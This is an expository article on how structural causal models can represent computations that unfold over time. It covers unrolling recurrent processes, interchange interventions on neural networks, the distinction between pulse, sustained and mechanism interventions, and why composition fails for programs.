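# Representing temporally extended and recurrent computation with structural causal models

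## Causal models and what it means for a system to implement a computation

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the values of others. Such models go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who used them in 1921, and Judea Pearl's work later made them popular in artificial intelligence. They are used to predict how the rest of a system would change if someone intervened to set the value of one part. Epidemiologists apply them to bodies and economists to markets. More recently, researchers have applied them to computer programs and neural networks, where an experimenter can read any internal value and overwrite it exactly.

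A standard structural causal model is static. Each variable has one value, and no variable depends on itself, directly or through others. A computation, however, runs in time, overwrites its own variables, repeats steps, and often stops at a time that depends on the data. To represent it, we can give every variable a separate copy for each time step, allow loops among the equations and look for values that satisfy them all at once, admit infinitely many variables, or treat the program itself as the causal model. With each approach, we can answer some questions but not others. The choice matters in practice for recurrent neural networks, which repeatedly apply the same update to a stored state, and for transformers, the networks behind current language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

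All of these methods build on the static model and on an older question about when a physical system carries out a given computation.

### A circuit as a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a set of functions, one per variable. The function for a variable is its mechanism. It takes the values of some other variables, the parents, and returns a value. Their example is a circuit with four binary inputs, A1 to A4, and three gates:

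- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

An XNOR gate returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. B1 is 1 when the first pair matches, B2 is 1 when the second pair matches, and C is 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use the same problem, the hierarchical equality task, to test abstract reasoning in children and animals.

The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second while the other variables are held fixed at some set of values. Here, arrows run from the A's to the B's and from the B's to C. The model is acyclic, meaning that its arrows form no loops.

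A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations. With inputs (1, 1, 0, 1), the solution has B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If we set B2 to 1 in this way, C becomes 1, even though A3 and A4 still differ. No ordinary run of the circuit contains that combination of values, so interventions provide information that a record of past runs does not.

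An acyclic model with finitely many variables has exactly one solution. Because no arrows form a loop, the variables can be ordered so that every parent comes before its children. The first variable has no parents, so its mechanism is a constant that fixes its value. The values of earlier variables then determine each later one, so exactly one solution exists. The same argument holds after a hard intervention, which replaces a mechanism with a constant. This only removes arrows, so it cannot create a loop. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, prove that acyclic models are uniquely solvable in a more general setting with random background variables. The argument can fail with infinitely many variables. In an endless chain where every variable copies the next one, every variable has a parent, and all zeros and all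 ones are both solutions.

Solving a computational model amounts to running the computation forward, so Geiger, Harding and Icard write Run(M) for the solution of a model M.

### Chalmers, Putnam and the rock

What must be true of a physical device for it to implement the three-gate circuit, rather than some other computation or none? In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that it is useless to require only that some mapping exist from the device's physical states to the states of the computation, because every ordinary open system would then implement every finite-state automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for passing from one to the next).

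Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument that it does, using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 as the example. Signals from outside keep changing the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same total physical state, and its seven minutes divide into seven distinct stages, s1 to s7. For a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, he defines A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then passes through ABABABA, just as the machine would. The same method works for any other machine of this type.

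Chalmers objects that such a mapping captures only a single history. To implement a machine, a system must satisfy what he calls strong conditionals. For a transition from A to B, this means that if the system were in a physical state that stands for A, however it got there, it would go on to a state that stands for B. This must hold for every transition in the machine's table, including those that never occur. The rock meets neither requirement. In slightly different surroundings it might have been in a different state at 12:03, and nothing in it corresponds to states that the machine did not visit.

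Chalmers himself shows that the counterfactual requirement alone is too easy to satisfy. With a clock (a part that steps reliably through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it), the rock satisfies every strong conditional of every automaton without inputs. When there are inputs, a system with a dial and a record of everything it has received implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour. So a device that prints zero whatever it receives would, with a recorder and a dial attached, implement a machine that tests each number for primality and then prints zero regardless of the result.

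Chalmers blames the formalism, in which a state is a label without parts. He replaces it with the combinatorial state automaton (CSA), whose state is a vector. Each component takes one of finitely many values, and a rule gives its new value from the old vector and the input. The squares of a Turing machine's tape fit this form, as do the variables and registers of an ordinary program. A physical system implements a CSA when its state divides into components in distinct physical regions, a map pairs the values of those components with the formal ones, and each formal transition has a reliable causal counterpart. The number of conditions grows quickly with the size of the CSA. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives the example of a CSA with a thousand components of ten values each. Implementing it requires satisfying at least 10^1000 conditionals,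 which an arbitrary wall has no realistic chance of doing.

The account depends heavily on the separate-regions condition. Without it, one could define "component 3 has value 7" as a huge disjunction of total physical states, and the requirements would collapse into those for an automaton with unstructured states. Chalmers concedes that the condition is probably too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a variable's value around and finds it by a pointer. The account is also slightly too weak, because a system in which every component copied the entire previous state and input would pass the test. With three components, its strings would triple in length at each step and grow about 5 × 10^47 times longer in a hundred steps, so no such system will ever exist. Chalmers still regards it as a false implementation and leaves open what condition would exclude it. The definition also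 puts no limit on how complicated a component's rule may be, so a CSA can finish a whole calculation in one transition, and the formalism does not distinguish an algorithm from a lookup table of its results.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) shares the core of his answer. It holds that a system implements a computation only if its mechanisms make systematic differences to later states under intervention. Passing through "a sequence that can be retrospectively mapped onto a computation" is not enough.

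### Implementation as causal abstraction

Chalmers compares a formal machine with a physical system, and leaves the word "causes" to ordinary understanding. Geiger, Harding and Icard put a causal model on each side. A claim that a brain or a chip implements something has to begin, on their view, with a causal model of the brain or chip. Call this detailed model L and the simpler computational model H. Two maps connect them: τ turns an assignment of values in L into an assignment in H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Write Run(L, i) for the solution of L under intervention i. The condition is

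τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i to which ω assigns a counterpart. One can intervene on the detailed system and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. Both routes must end at the same assignment.

A constructive abstraction restricts the form of τ. Before any testing, the analyst partitions the low-level variables into one group for each high-level variable, plus a group for any leftover variables, which are ignored. Each group except the ignored one has a map from its values to those of its high-level variable. The partition and these maps form the alignment, which determines τ and ω.

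Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a thirteen-variable neural network that matches the circuit. It has four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units and one output Y. In the first hidden layer,

- U1 = max(0, X1 − X2) and U2 = max(0, X2 − X1)
- U3 = max(0, X3 − X4) and U4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

Let s = U1 + U2 and t = U3 + U4. The second hidden layer computes max(0, s − t), max(0, t − s), s and t. The output is the sum of the first two minus 0.99 times each of the other two, with negative results set to zero, so Y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99(s + t)).

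In the alignment, each A corresponds to its X. B1 corresponds to the pair U1 and U2 and is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to U3 and U4 in the same way. C is 1 when Y is at most 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

| Inputs | Intervention on the network | U1 to U4 | Y | Translated B1, B2, C | Matching intervention on the circuit | Circuit's B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
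| 1, 1, 0, 1 | none | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | none | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | U3 = 0, U4 = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | B2 = 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | none | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 | none | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | U3 = 0, U4 = 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | B2 = 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last column agrees with the translated values in every row. The remaining cases also agree, because on binary inputs s and t are each 0 or 1, and Y depends only on s and t. Y is 0 when they are equal and 0.01 when they differ, which matches the circuit's rule for C.

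The match holds only for hidden values that some input produces. If the inputs are again (1, 1, 0, 1) and we force U3 and U4 both to 5, which no binary input can do, the equality test would translate them as B2 = 1, and the circuit would give C = 1. But Y is now 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which translates as C = 0. The map for B2 must therefore be partial, meaning it is undefined on such values.

### Interchange interventions

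Both interventions in the table are interchange interventions, which set an internal variable to the value it takes on a different input. The original input is called the base and the other the source. For example, the pair U3 = 0, U4 = 1 comes from the source (0, 0, 0, 1). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes the sum of the first two numbers at some internal location. To test this, we run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations at that location with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

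They then tried it on a harder problem, deciding whether one English sentence follows from another, using data labelled by a known tree-shaped logical procedure. A classifier built on the language model BERT got 88 per cent of test items right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly implemented the procedure's causal structure. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, got 46 per cent right, and the interventions revealed no such structure in it.

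Researchers report graded results of this kind as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it as an average over a probability distribution on the interventions. If base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Testing every combination of base and source inputs is feasible only for small problems. The hierarchical equality task, with three possible shapes in each of four positions, has 81 inputs, but 6,561 combinations of base and source for a single internal variable and 531,441 for two variables with separate sources.

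### Which mappings to allow

The hand-built network divides neatly into groups of neurons because its weights were chosen by hand. Training tends to spread one quantity over many neurons and to make each neuron encode several quantities. When researchers trained a network on the hierarchical equality task, they found no grouping of neurons that matched the circuit, but they did find a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow the low-level variables to be recoded by an invertible map. In their final definition, a system implements a computation if, for some recoding from a suitable class, the computation's model is a constructive abstraction of the recoded model.

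A causal account of implementation must restrict which recodings of a system's states are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on a task that requires naming the indirect object of a sentence. Putnam's objection that even a rock implements every computation therefore applies when recodings are unrestricted, even if the match must also hold under interventions.

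Linear maps avoid that theorem, but they can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment about a language model with a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A neuron is added that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. Suppose a high-level variable is aligned with a direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb-number direction. Swapping its value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also moves the activations along the verb-number direction, which changes "is" to "are". The test would wrongly suggest that the model chooses verb number by gender. The same paper reports such features in experiments on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only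 slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard know of the 2025 theorem but keep their definition. Even a contorted mapping gives exact control over the network for every hypothetical the algorithm covers, and they accept this as a minimal notion of implementation. Such a mapping may lack explanatory value, which they tie to prediction on new inputs and after further training. Their position is consistent, but it makes a claim of implementation easy to satisfy. The claim becomes informative when its author states which mappings were allowed and shows that the match holds on inputs that were not used to find it.

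### An assignment is not an equation

In a program, the line x := x + 1 reads x, adds one and stores the result, so a variable that held 4 now holds 5. Treated as a mechanism, the line becomes the equation x = x + 1, which no number satisfies, so there is no solution for Run to denote. The graph also has an arrow from x to itself, so the variables can't be ordered with parents before children.

Chalmers's automata avoid this problem because their rules give new values from old ones, so the step is a transition from a vector with 4 in some position to a vector with 5 there. In a static causal model, the old and new values must share a single variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless propose that the components of a CSA's state, and the cells of a Turing machine's tape, can serve as the variables of a causal model. An intervention on a cell then fixes its value and prevents later rewriting.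 But what a machine writes in a cell can depend on what the cell held before, so a model with one variable per cell will in general be cyclic, while their definition of Run assumes an acyclic model.

They address the gap in a footnote, writing that it sometimes makes sense to "unravel" a cyclic system "so that it becomes acyclic through time". Unravelling, or unrolling, gives x a copy for each step, so the program line becomes x1 = x0 + 1, which has one solution for every starting value. The footnote leaves open which systems permit this, how many copies a loop of unknown length needs, and what it means to hold a tape cell at 1 once that cell has become a thousand variables.

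## Unrolling a process into a graph without loops

In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), Joseph Halpern considered how to interpret equations that depend on each other in a circle, as those for supply and demand do. One of his suggestions was to unroll them by replacing each variable Y with a family of variables Y0, Y1, Y2 and so on, one for each time step. The equation for a variable at time t can then depend on outside inputs up to and including t, but on the other variables only at earlier times, so the new equations have no loops. The method used for x := x + 1 therefore works for any process that moves in discrete steps.

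### Building the graph

1. Choose the state. The state s(t) is the set of values at time t that, with later inputs, fixes everything that follows. For an ordinary program this means the contents of its variables and its current position in the code.
2. Write the update rule s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t+1)), where x(t+1) is the input that arrives at step t+1. If the state has several components, F has one function for each.
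3. Make one copy of every component for each time from 0 to T, and one copy of the input for each time from 1 to T. The copies at time 0 have constant mechanisms, the start values. Each later copy has the matching function in F as its mechanism.
4. Draw an arrow from a component at time t to a component at time t+1 if the second depends on the first, and from x(t+1) to the components at t+1 that use it.

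The result is the unrolled graph, in which no arrow runs backwards in time. An input has the same time index as the state it feeds, but it has no parents, so it can't be part of a loop. If the process is random, the random draws are additional inputs.

The previous section's argument about acyclic models shows that the unrolled graph of a finite run has exactly one solution under every hard intervention. Induction on t extends this to infinite runs. At time 0, each component is fixed at either its start value or the value the intervention imposes. Suppose every variable up to time t has exactly one possible value. The input at t+1 is a constant, and each component of s(t+1) is either set by the intervention or computed by F from s(t) and x(t+1), so every variable at t+1 also has exactly one possible value.

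The proof needs only a first step and a function F. F may be discontinuous or differ at every step, as it does when the steps are network layers with their own weights. The induction reaches every step of an endless run because only finitely many steps come before any given one. It does not work for the endless chain from the previous section, which has no first variable. Models with loops are not guaranteed a solution either. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* contains a model with one solution that has none once we fix a single variable.

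### The parity register

A parity register stores one bit and flips it whenever a 1 arrives, so the bit shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its rule is p(t) = p(t−1) XOR x(t), where x(t) is the input at step t, p(0) = 0, and XOR gives 1 if its two arguments differ. Unrolling four steps gives nine variables, p(0) through p(4) and x(1) through x(4).

| Step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
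| Input x(t) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p(t), no intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p(t), with p(2) set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting p(2) to 0 leaves p(1) unchanged and flips every later value. The later values also no longer depend on x(1) or x(2). Without the intervention, changing x(1) from 1 to 0 would change the final value from 1 to 0, but with p(2) set to 0, the final value is 0 either way.

The same rule without time indices is p = p XOR x. If x is 1, no value of p satisfies it, and if x is 0, both values do. The unrolled version also lets us specify when we intervene. Here we changed p at only one step, which differs from holding it at 0 throughout or replacing the XOR rule.

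### How long a step lasts

The modeler chooses how much happens between t and t+1, and this choice determines which interventions the graph can represent. In a processor, a step may be a clock tick or an instruction. In a neural network, it may be one layer or a whole pass through the network.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues unroll bubble sort, which orders a list by going through it repeatedly. At each position, the algorithm compares the value it is carrying with the next one, leaves the smaller behind and carries the larger on. Their model has a row of variables for the list at the start of each pass, plus variables for each comparison and each carried value. If the list is 3, 1, 2, the first comparison leaves 1 and carries 3, the second leaves 2 and carries 3, and the pass ends with 1, 2, 3. If we set the carried value to 5 after the first comparison, the pass ends with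 1, 2, 5.

They then remove the comparisons and carried values, so that each row depends directly on the one before it. This coarser model still predicts the effect of altering the list between passes. It can't predict the effect of changing a carried value, because it has no variable for one. Testing a claim about single comparisons requires the finer steps.

A finer step also changes the meaning of "at step 10". Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, describe an agent who must finish an eight-hour task by Friday. In one version of the model a step is a minute, and a variable with 480 values tracks progress. In the other a step is a second. To compare the two, we move an intervention from minute n to second 60n and check that the values at minute i match those at second 60i. Gladyshev and colleagues call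 two models that pass this test rescalably equivalent, here with a coefficient of 60.

### Order within a step

Suppose two registers hold a = 1 and b = 0, and a program consists of the lines a := b and b := a. If both lines take effect at once, each register receives the other's old value, which gives a = 0 and b = 1, and the unrolled graph has arrows from b(0) to a(1) and from a(0) to b(1). If the lines run in order, a becomes 0 and b then copies the new a, so both end at 0. The arrow into b(1) then comes from a(1), within the same step.

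A compact graph with one node per variable hides the difference, since in both cases it shows a and b pointing at each other. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023) defines operations for rolling up an unrolled graph and unrolling it again, and shows that different unrolled graphs can roll up to the same compact one. To build the unrolled graph from a wiring diagram with loops, we therefore also need to know when each connection acts.

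The update order is also a choice in neural networks with feedback. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, consider a model of the visual system as a hierarchy of areas with bottom-up, top-down and lateral connections. They start with one full sweep from the input upwards, then update the areas in ascending order at each later step. They note that other orders are possible.

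Arrows within a step create no loop in the unrolled graph if they form none among themselves. The induction then goes through the variables of one step, parents first, before it moves to the next step. Researchers who infer causal graphs from time series often assume that the arrows within a step form no loop. For example, *SC3D* (2026) requires each time slice to be acyclic and derives from this that the whole unrolled graph is acyclic.

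In an unrolled graph, feedback has to pass through at least one earlier step. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) applies this to materials under load, where damage reduces stress and stress causes more damage. Its model lets stress and damage affect each other only across time, through variables that record the material's history. This works because the model takes the strain (the deformation) as measured. In the loaded body, the strain also depends on how the material responds. The model describes a single point and leaves out this further loop.

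Substitution can remove an arrow within a step, but the resulting equation can be wrong when we intervene. In the ordered program, b(1) = a(1) and a(1) = b(0), so substitution gives b(1) = b(0). If b(0) = 0 and we set a(1) to 1, the program stores 1 in b, but the substituted equation still gives 0. It is safer to split the step in two and include in the state a counter that records which line comes next.

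Gladyshev and colleagues rule out arrows within a time step. They attribute such arrows to limited observation, since someone who samples a process too slowly can't separate a cause from its effect. A model meant as a complete description should have steps short enough to separate the two. This is a reasonable demand for computations, because the order of operations is known and one can always choose a shorter step, though shorter steps make the graph larger.

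### Updates that look further back

Some rules use values from several steps ago. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two, y(t) = y(t−1) + y(t−2). The latest number alone is not a state, since a 1 can be followed by a 1 or a 2. If we add a second variable z(t) = y(t−1), the pair (y, z) is a state, with the one-step rules y(t+1) = y(t) + z(t) and z(t+1) = y(t). In general, the state for a rule that uses the last k values consists of the current value and the k−1 before it.

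Gladyshev and colleagues prove that this always works. Given a model with delays of any bounded length, they add a chain of extra variables for each delayed one. The first link copies the variable, and each subsequent link copies the previous link one step later. At the start of a run, the chains hold a special value meaning "undefined". A variable whose equation needs an undefined value keeps its old value.

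They then show by induction that the two models agree on all the original variables, under every intervention on those variables. Both start from the same values. Suppose they agree up to step n, and consider a variable at step n+1. If the intervention fixes the variable, it has the imposed value in both models. Otherwise, if the run is long enough, the chains hold the past values that the original equation uses, so both models apply the same function to the same values. If the run is too short, both keep the old value. The new model's size is at most about the square of the original's.

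As printed, the construction is off by one. The first link already lags its variable by one step, so its value is two steps old when the next update uses it. A delay of k should use link k−1, a delay of one should use the variable itself, and the rule for the start of a run should change to match. The theorem still holds after this correction, so *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) uses only one-step delays.

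The equivalence covers only interventions on the original variables. The longer model also has stored copies of earlier values, which one can change separately. In the Fibonacci sequence, y(3) = 2, y(4) = 3 and y(5) = 5. If we set z(4), the stored copy of y(3), to 0, then y(4) is still 3 but y(5) becomes 3, because y(4) is computed from y(3) itself and y(5) from the copy. The version with a two-step delay has no such copy, and setting y(3) to 0 there changes y(4) too, to 1. Which version is right depends on whether the device has a memory cell for the previous number, as a program that computes the sequence in the usual way does.

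### A static model read as a time series

Halpern's suggestion concerned existing equations written without time. Gladyshev and colleagues develop it into a general method. They take a static model, which may contain loops, and assume that each equation takes exactly one step to act. Given starting values for the variables and a series of outside inputs, they compute each new set of values by applying all the equations to the previous set. The result is a temporal structural equation model, whose equations give each variable's next value from previous values.

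One example is a medicine that works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. T is 1 when the patient takes a dose and 0 otherwise. R represents recovery and can be 0, 1/2 (after one dose) or 1 (recovered). If T = 1, R rises by 1/2 at the next step, until it reaches 1 and stays there. If T = 0 and the patient has not recovered, R returns to 0. With doses at steps 2, 4 and 5, R is 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1 from step 0 to step 6, and remains 1.

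R depends on itself, so the static model has a loop, and its solutions are useless. When T = 1, only R = 1 satisfies the equation for R, which would mean that a single dose cures the patient. When T = 0, both R = 0 and R = 1 satisfy it. When the model is read over time, the loop represents the lasting effect of past doses on the patient.

The timing is an assumption that the static model doesn't contain, and the paper acknowledges that its method can't extract it from models that were not built with time in mind. Timing can matter even without a loop. Let B = A and C = A XOR B. In the static model, C is always 0. If every equation takes one step and A changes from 0 to 1, C becomes 1 for a single step, because the change in A reaches C directly one step before it reaches C through B. Real circuits produce such brief false signals when their paths have unequal delays. The equations B = A and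 C = A XOR B don't determine whether a particular system does.

### When the state is too small

A wrong choice of state can go unnoticed in ordinary runs. Suppose a second parity device has a hidden bit q and a display p. The hidden bit follows q(t) = q(t−1) XOR x(t), and the display copies it, p(t) = q(t). Someone who sees only the display would describe it with the simple register's rule, p(t) = p(t−1) XOR x(t). This rule is right for every input, but it can fail when we set the display to 0 at step 2.

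| Step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x(t) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p(t), no intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p(2) set to 0, prediction with p as the state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p(2) set to 0, what the device does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The display recovers at once because the device recomputes it from q. The unrolled graph with p alone has no loops and exactly one solution, but the uniqueness proof shows only that the graph yields one prediction, not that the prediction is correct. A set of values counts as a state only if it determines what follows however the system came to have those values, including by intervention. The combination p = 0 and q = 1 never occurs in an ordinary run, but it does occur when someone resets the display.

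Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) have a similar structure. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) sets out their equations. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state c and a hidden state h:

- c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · c̃(t)
- h(t) = o(t) · c(t)

Multiplication is component by component. The LSTM's gates f, i and o, which control how much passes through, and the candidate values c̃ all depend on h(t−1) and the new input. If we overwrite only h, the next step combines the imposed h with the old c. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, c carries over almost unchanged, and the imposed h has little effect beyond its influence on the next output gate. An unrolled graph with h as its only state would leave out the effect of the old c. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025)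 join h and c into one vector before they intervene on an LSTM.

Sometimes the state has the right variables but too few values. In another example from Gladyshev and colleagues, a thrown rock takes several steps, say four, to reach a bottle. For single throws, it is enough to have one variable for the rock's position, with 0 for no rock in flight and 1 to 3 for the places on the way. But if we intervene to add a second throw two steps after the first, there are two rocks in the air and the variable can hold only one position. A model that restarts the position with each throw would have the bottle break at step 6, when it actually breaks at step 4. The variable has to record whether a rock is at each of the three places, which takes eight values instead of four.

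A transformer's state may have to include the whole token sequence, not only the vector of activations at the latest token. Grant and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to produce as many response tokens as they had seen demonstration tokens. They then replaced the whole vector that the first layer had computed at the latest position with one from a different sequence, and let the network continue. If that vector were the state, the network should have continued as in the other sequence. Instead, it continued as in the original sequence in 96.4 per cent of trials, or 94.9 per cent for networks trained on sequences that also contained filler tokens. These transformers recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so their state must include the token sequence, which grows by one entry per step.

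## Interventions at one moment, throughout a run, and on the rule itself

In a static causal model, "set P to 123" is a complete instruction because P has only one value. *Towards a Scientific Method for Dynamical Systems* (2020) takes a population P that lives on a resource R, with a copy of each variable for each time step, and considers what do(P = 123) would then mean, using Judea Pearl's notation for a hard intervention. The instruction lacks only a time, which we can supply, although the paper calls Pearl's interventions "fatally unfit for direct application to dynamical systems". We can set P to 123 at a single step, hold it there throughout the run, or change the rule by which the population grows. A model can correctly predict the result of one of these interventions and be wrong about another.

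### Three interventions on the parity register

Let p be one component of the state, with the update rule p(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)).

- A pulse intervention at step k sets p(k) = v. At every other step, p(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)) as before.
- A sustained intervention sets p(t) = v at every step t.
- A mechanism change at step k keeps p(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)) for t < k and puts p(t) = G(s(t−1), x(t)) for t ≥ k, where G is a different function.

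A pulse intervention removes very few edges from the graph. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an introduction to finding causes in time series, describes it as clamping one variable at time t and deleting the edges that enter that copy of the variable. A window intervention lasts longer than a pulse but doesn't cover the whole run. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) gives a formula for windows in continuous time, which sets X(t) = x from t0 to t1 and releases X afterwards. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024) defines interventions as in the third formula, with the original equations before a start time and modified ones from then on.

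Here are all three interventions on the parity register, with the same inputs as before. The mechanism change replaces XOR with OR, which gives 1 if at least one of its arguments is 1.

| Step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x(t) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p(t), no intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p(t), pulse: p(2) = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p(t), sustained: p = 0 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
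| p(t), mechanism change: OR from step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pulse removes two arrows, those from p(1) and x(2) into p(2). Later inputs still flip the bit. The sustained intervention removes all eight arrows into p(1) to p(4), so no input has any effect. The change to OR removes no arrows, but the register now records whether any 1 has arrived instead of whether the number of 1s is odd.

A sustained intervention is a series of pulses, one for each step. It is also a mechanism change in which G is a constant. Most mechanism changes can't be described as a series of pulses, because their G still depends on the state and the input.

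### Changing the state or changing the dynamics

A pulse can have a large effect without lastingly changing a system's behaviour. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model tumour that grows towards a maximum size. On day 10 a treatment cuts the tumour's volume by 60 per cent, to roughly its starting size. The tumour then repeats the same growth curve, ten days late, and approaches the same maximum. A trial would therefore show a benefit if the tumour were measured on day 15, but almost none if it were measured much later.

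Under one proposed test, an intervention has no effect on the dynamics if an untreated system, started from some other state or at some other time, would have followed the same course from then on. By this test, the treatment on day 10 does not affect the dynamics. In a version of the model with two competing types of cell, lowering the maximum volume of one type from 0.8 to 0.2 does affect them, because both types then follow curves that the original equations do not allow from any starting point.

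The parity register gives the same result. After the pulse, its values are 1, 0, 1, 0, the same as those of an untouched register with inputs 1, 1, 1, 1. Under the OR rule, a register that holds 1 and receives 1 still holds 1, which never happens under XOR. However, the test requires us to allow any combination of starting values, even one that only an intervention can produce, such as display 0 with hidden bit 1 in the previous section's second device.

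Holding a variable fixed suspends its rule for as long as the hold lasts. In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger considers gas in a cylinder with a movable piston. If we fix the piston and heat the gas, the pressure rises. If we then release the piston, the gas expands until its pressure again balances the weight on top, so heating changes the final volume but not the final pressure. In a physical system, some mechanism must also maintain the hold. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* includes a gentler intervention that adds a term λ(x − X) to the equation for X's rate of change, which pulls X towards x. As λ grows without limit, X becomes fixed at x, so a sustained intervention on a physical quantity is the extreme case of a change to its dynamics.

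### Holding a variable while a program runs

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), treats a program itself as a causal model. His programs are Turing machines whose tape stores the values of an unlimited list of variables. An intervention takes a program and some chosen variables with values, and produces a new program in two steps:

1. Add instructions at the beginning that write the chosen values on the tape.
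2. Before each original instruction, add a routine that checks whether the current cell belongs to a chosen variable. If it doesn't, the instruction runs as before. If it does, the machine carries out the instruction but leaves the cell unchanged.

The new program runs the old code but ignores every attempt to write to a chosen variable. The intervention lasts from before the first instruction until the program halts. To find out whether B would be true if A were, we hold A true, run the program, and see whether it halts with B true.

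Icard's main example is a story about three neighbours. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both like to help, but neither wants to if the other is already helping. On hearing that Alf is in trouble, each looks once to see whether the other is there. If not, each starts to prepare, and never looks again. Let A be 1 if Alf is in trouble, B and C be 1 if Bea and Cam go to help, and D and E be 1 if Bea and Cam intend to. All five start at 0. The program is:

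1. if A = 1 and C = 0 then D := 1
2. if A = 1 and B = 0 then E := 1
3. B := D
4. C := E

If we hold A at 1, line 1 sets D to 1 because C = 0, and line 2 sets E to 1 because B = 0. Lines 3 and 4 then set B and C to 1, so both neighbours go. If we hold both A and B at 1, line 2 leaves E at 0 because B = 1, so line 4 sets C to 0 and Cam stays at home.

If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both help, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping, Cam would not help. Both answers fit the story, but together they violate a basic principle of causal models.

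### The composition principle

The principle is called composition. If setting A to 1 would make B = 1 and C = 1, then setting both A and B to 1 would also make C = 1. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) credits the general result to Galles and Pearl and gives a version in which setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway does not affect the other variables.

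For a static model with unique solutions, the proof is short. In the solution under A = 1, B and C are both 1. Setting B to 1 as well replaces B's mechanism with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The old solution satisfies all of these equations, and there is only one solution, so C is still 1. If a model can have several solutions, replacing B's mechanism may introduce new ones. Halpern therefore weakens the principle for such models to guarantee only that some solution has the old values.

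A static reading of the story fails even under the weaker principle. Without time, the program becomes B = D, C = E, D = (A and not C) and E = (A and not B), and the dependencies form a loop from B to E to C to D and back to B. With A = 1, these equations have two solutions, and exactly one neighbour goes in each. The program's result, in which both go, is not a solution.

Icard explains that composition fails for programs because holding B at 1 from the start can interrupt the steps that would have led to C = 1. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) then worked out which principles hold for all programs under this kind of intervention, and found very few.

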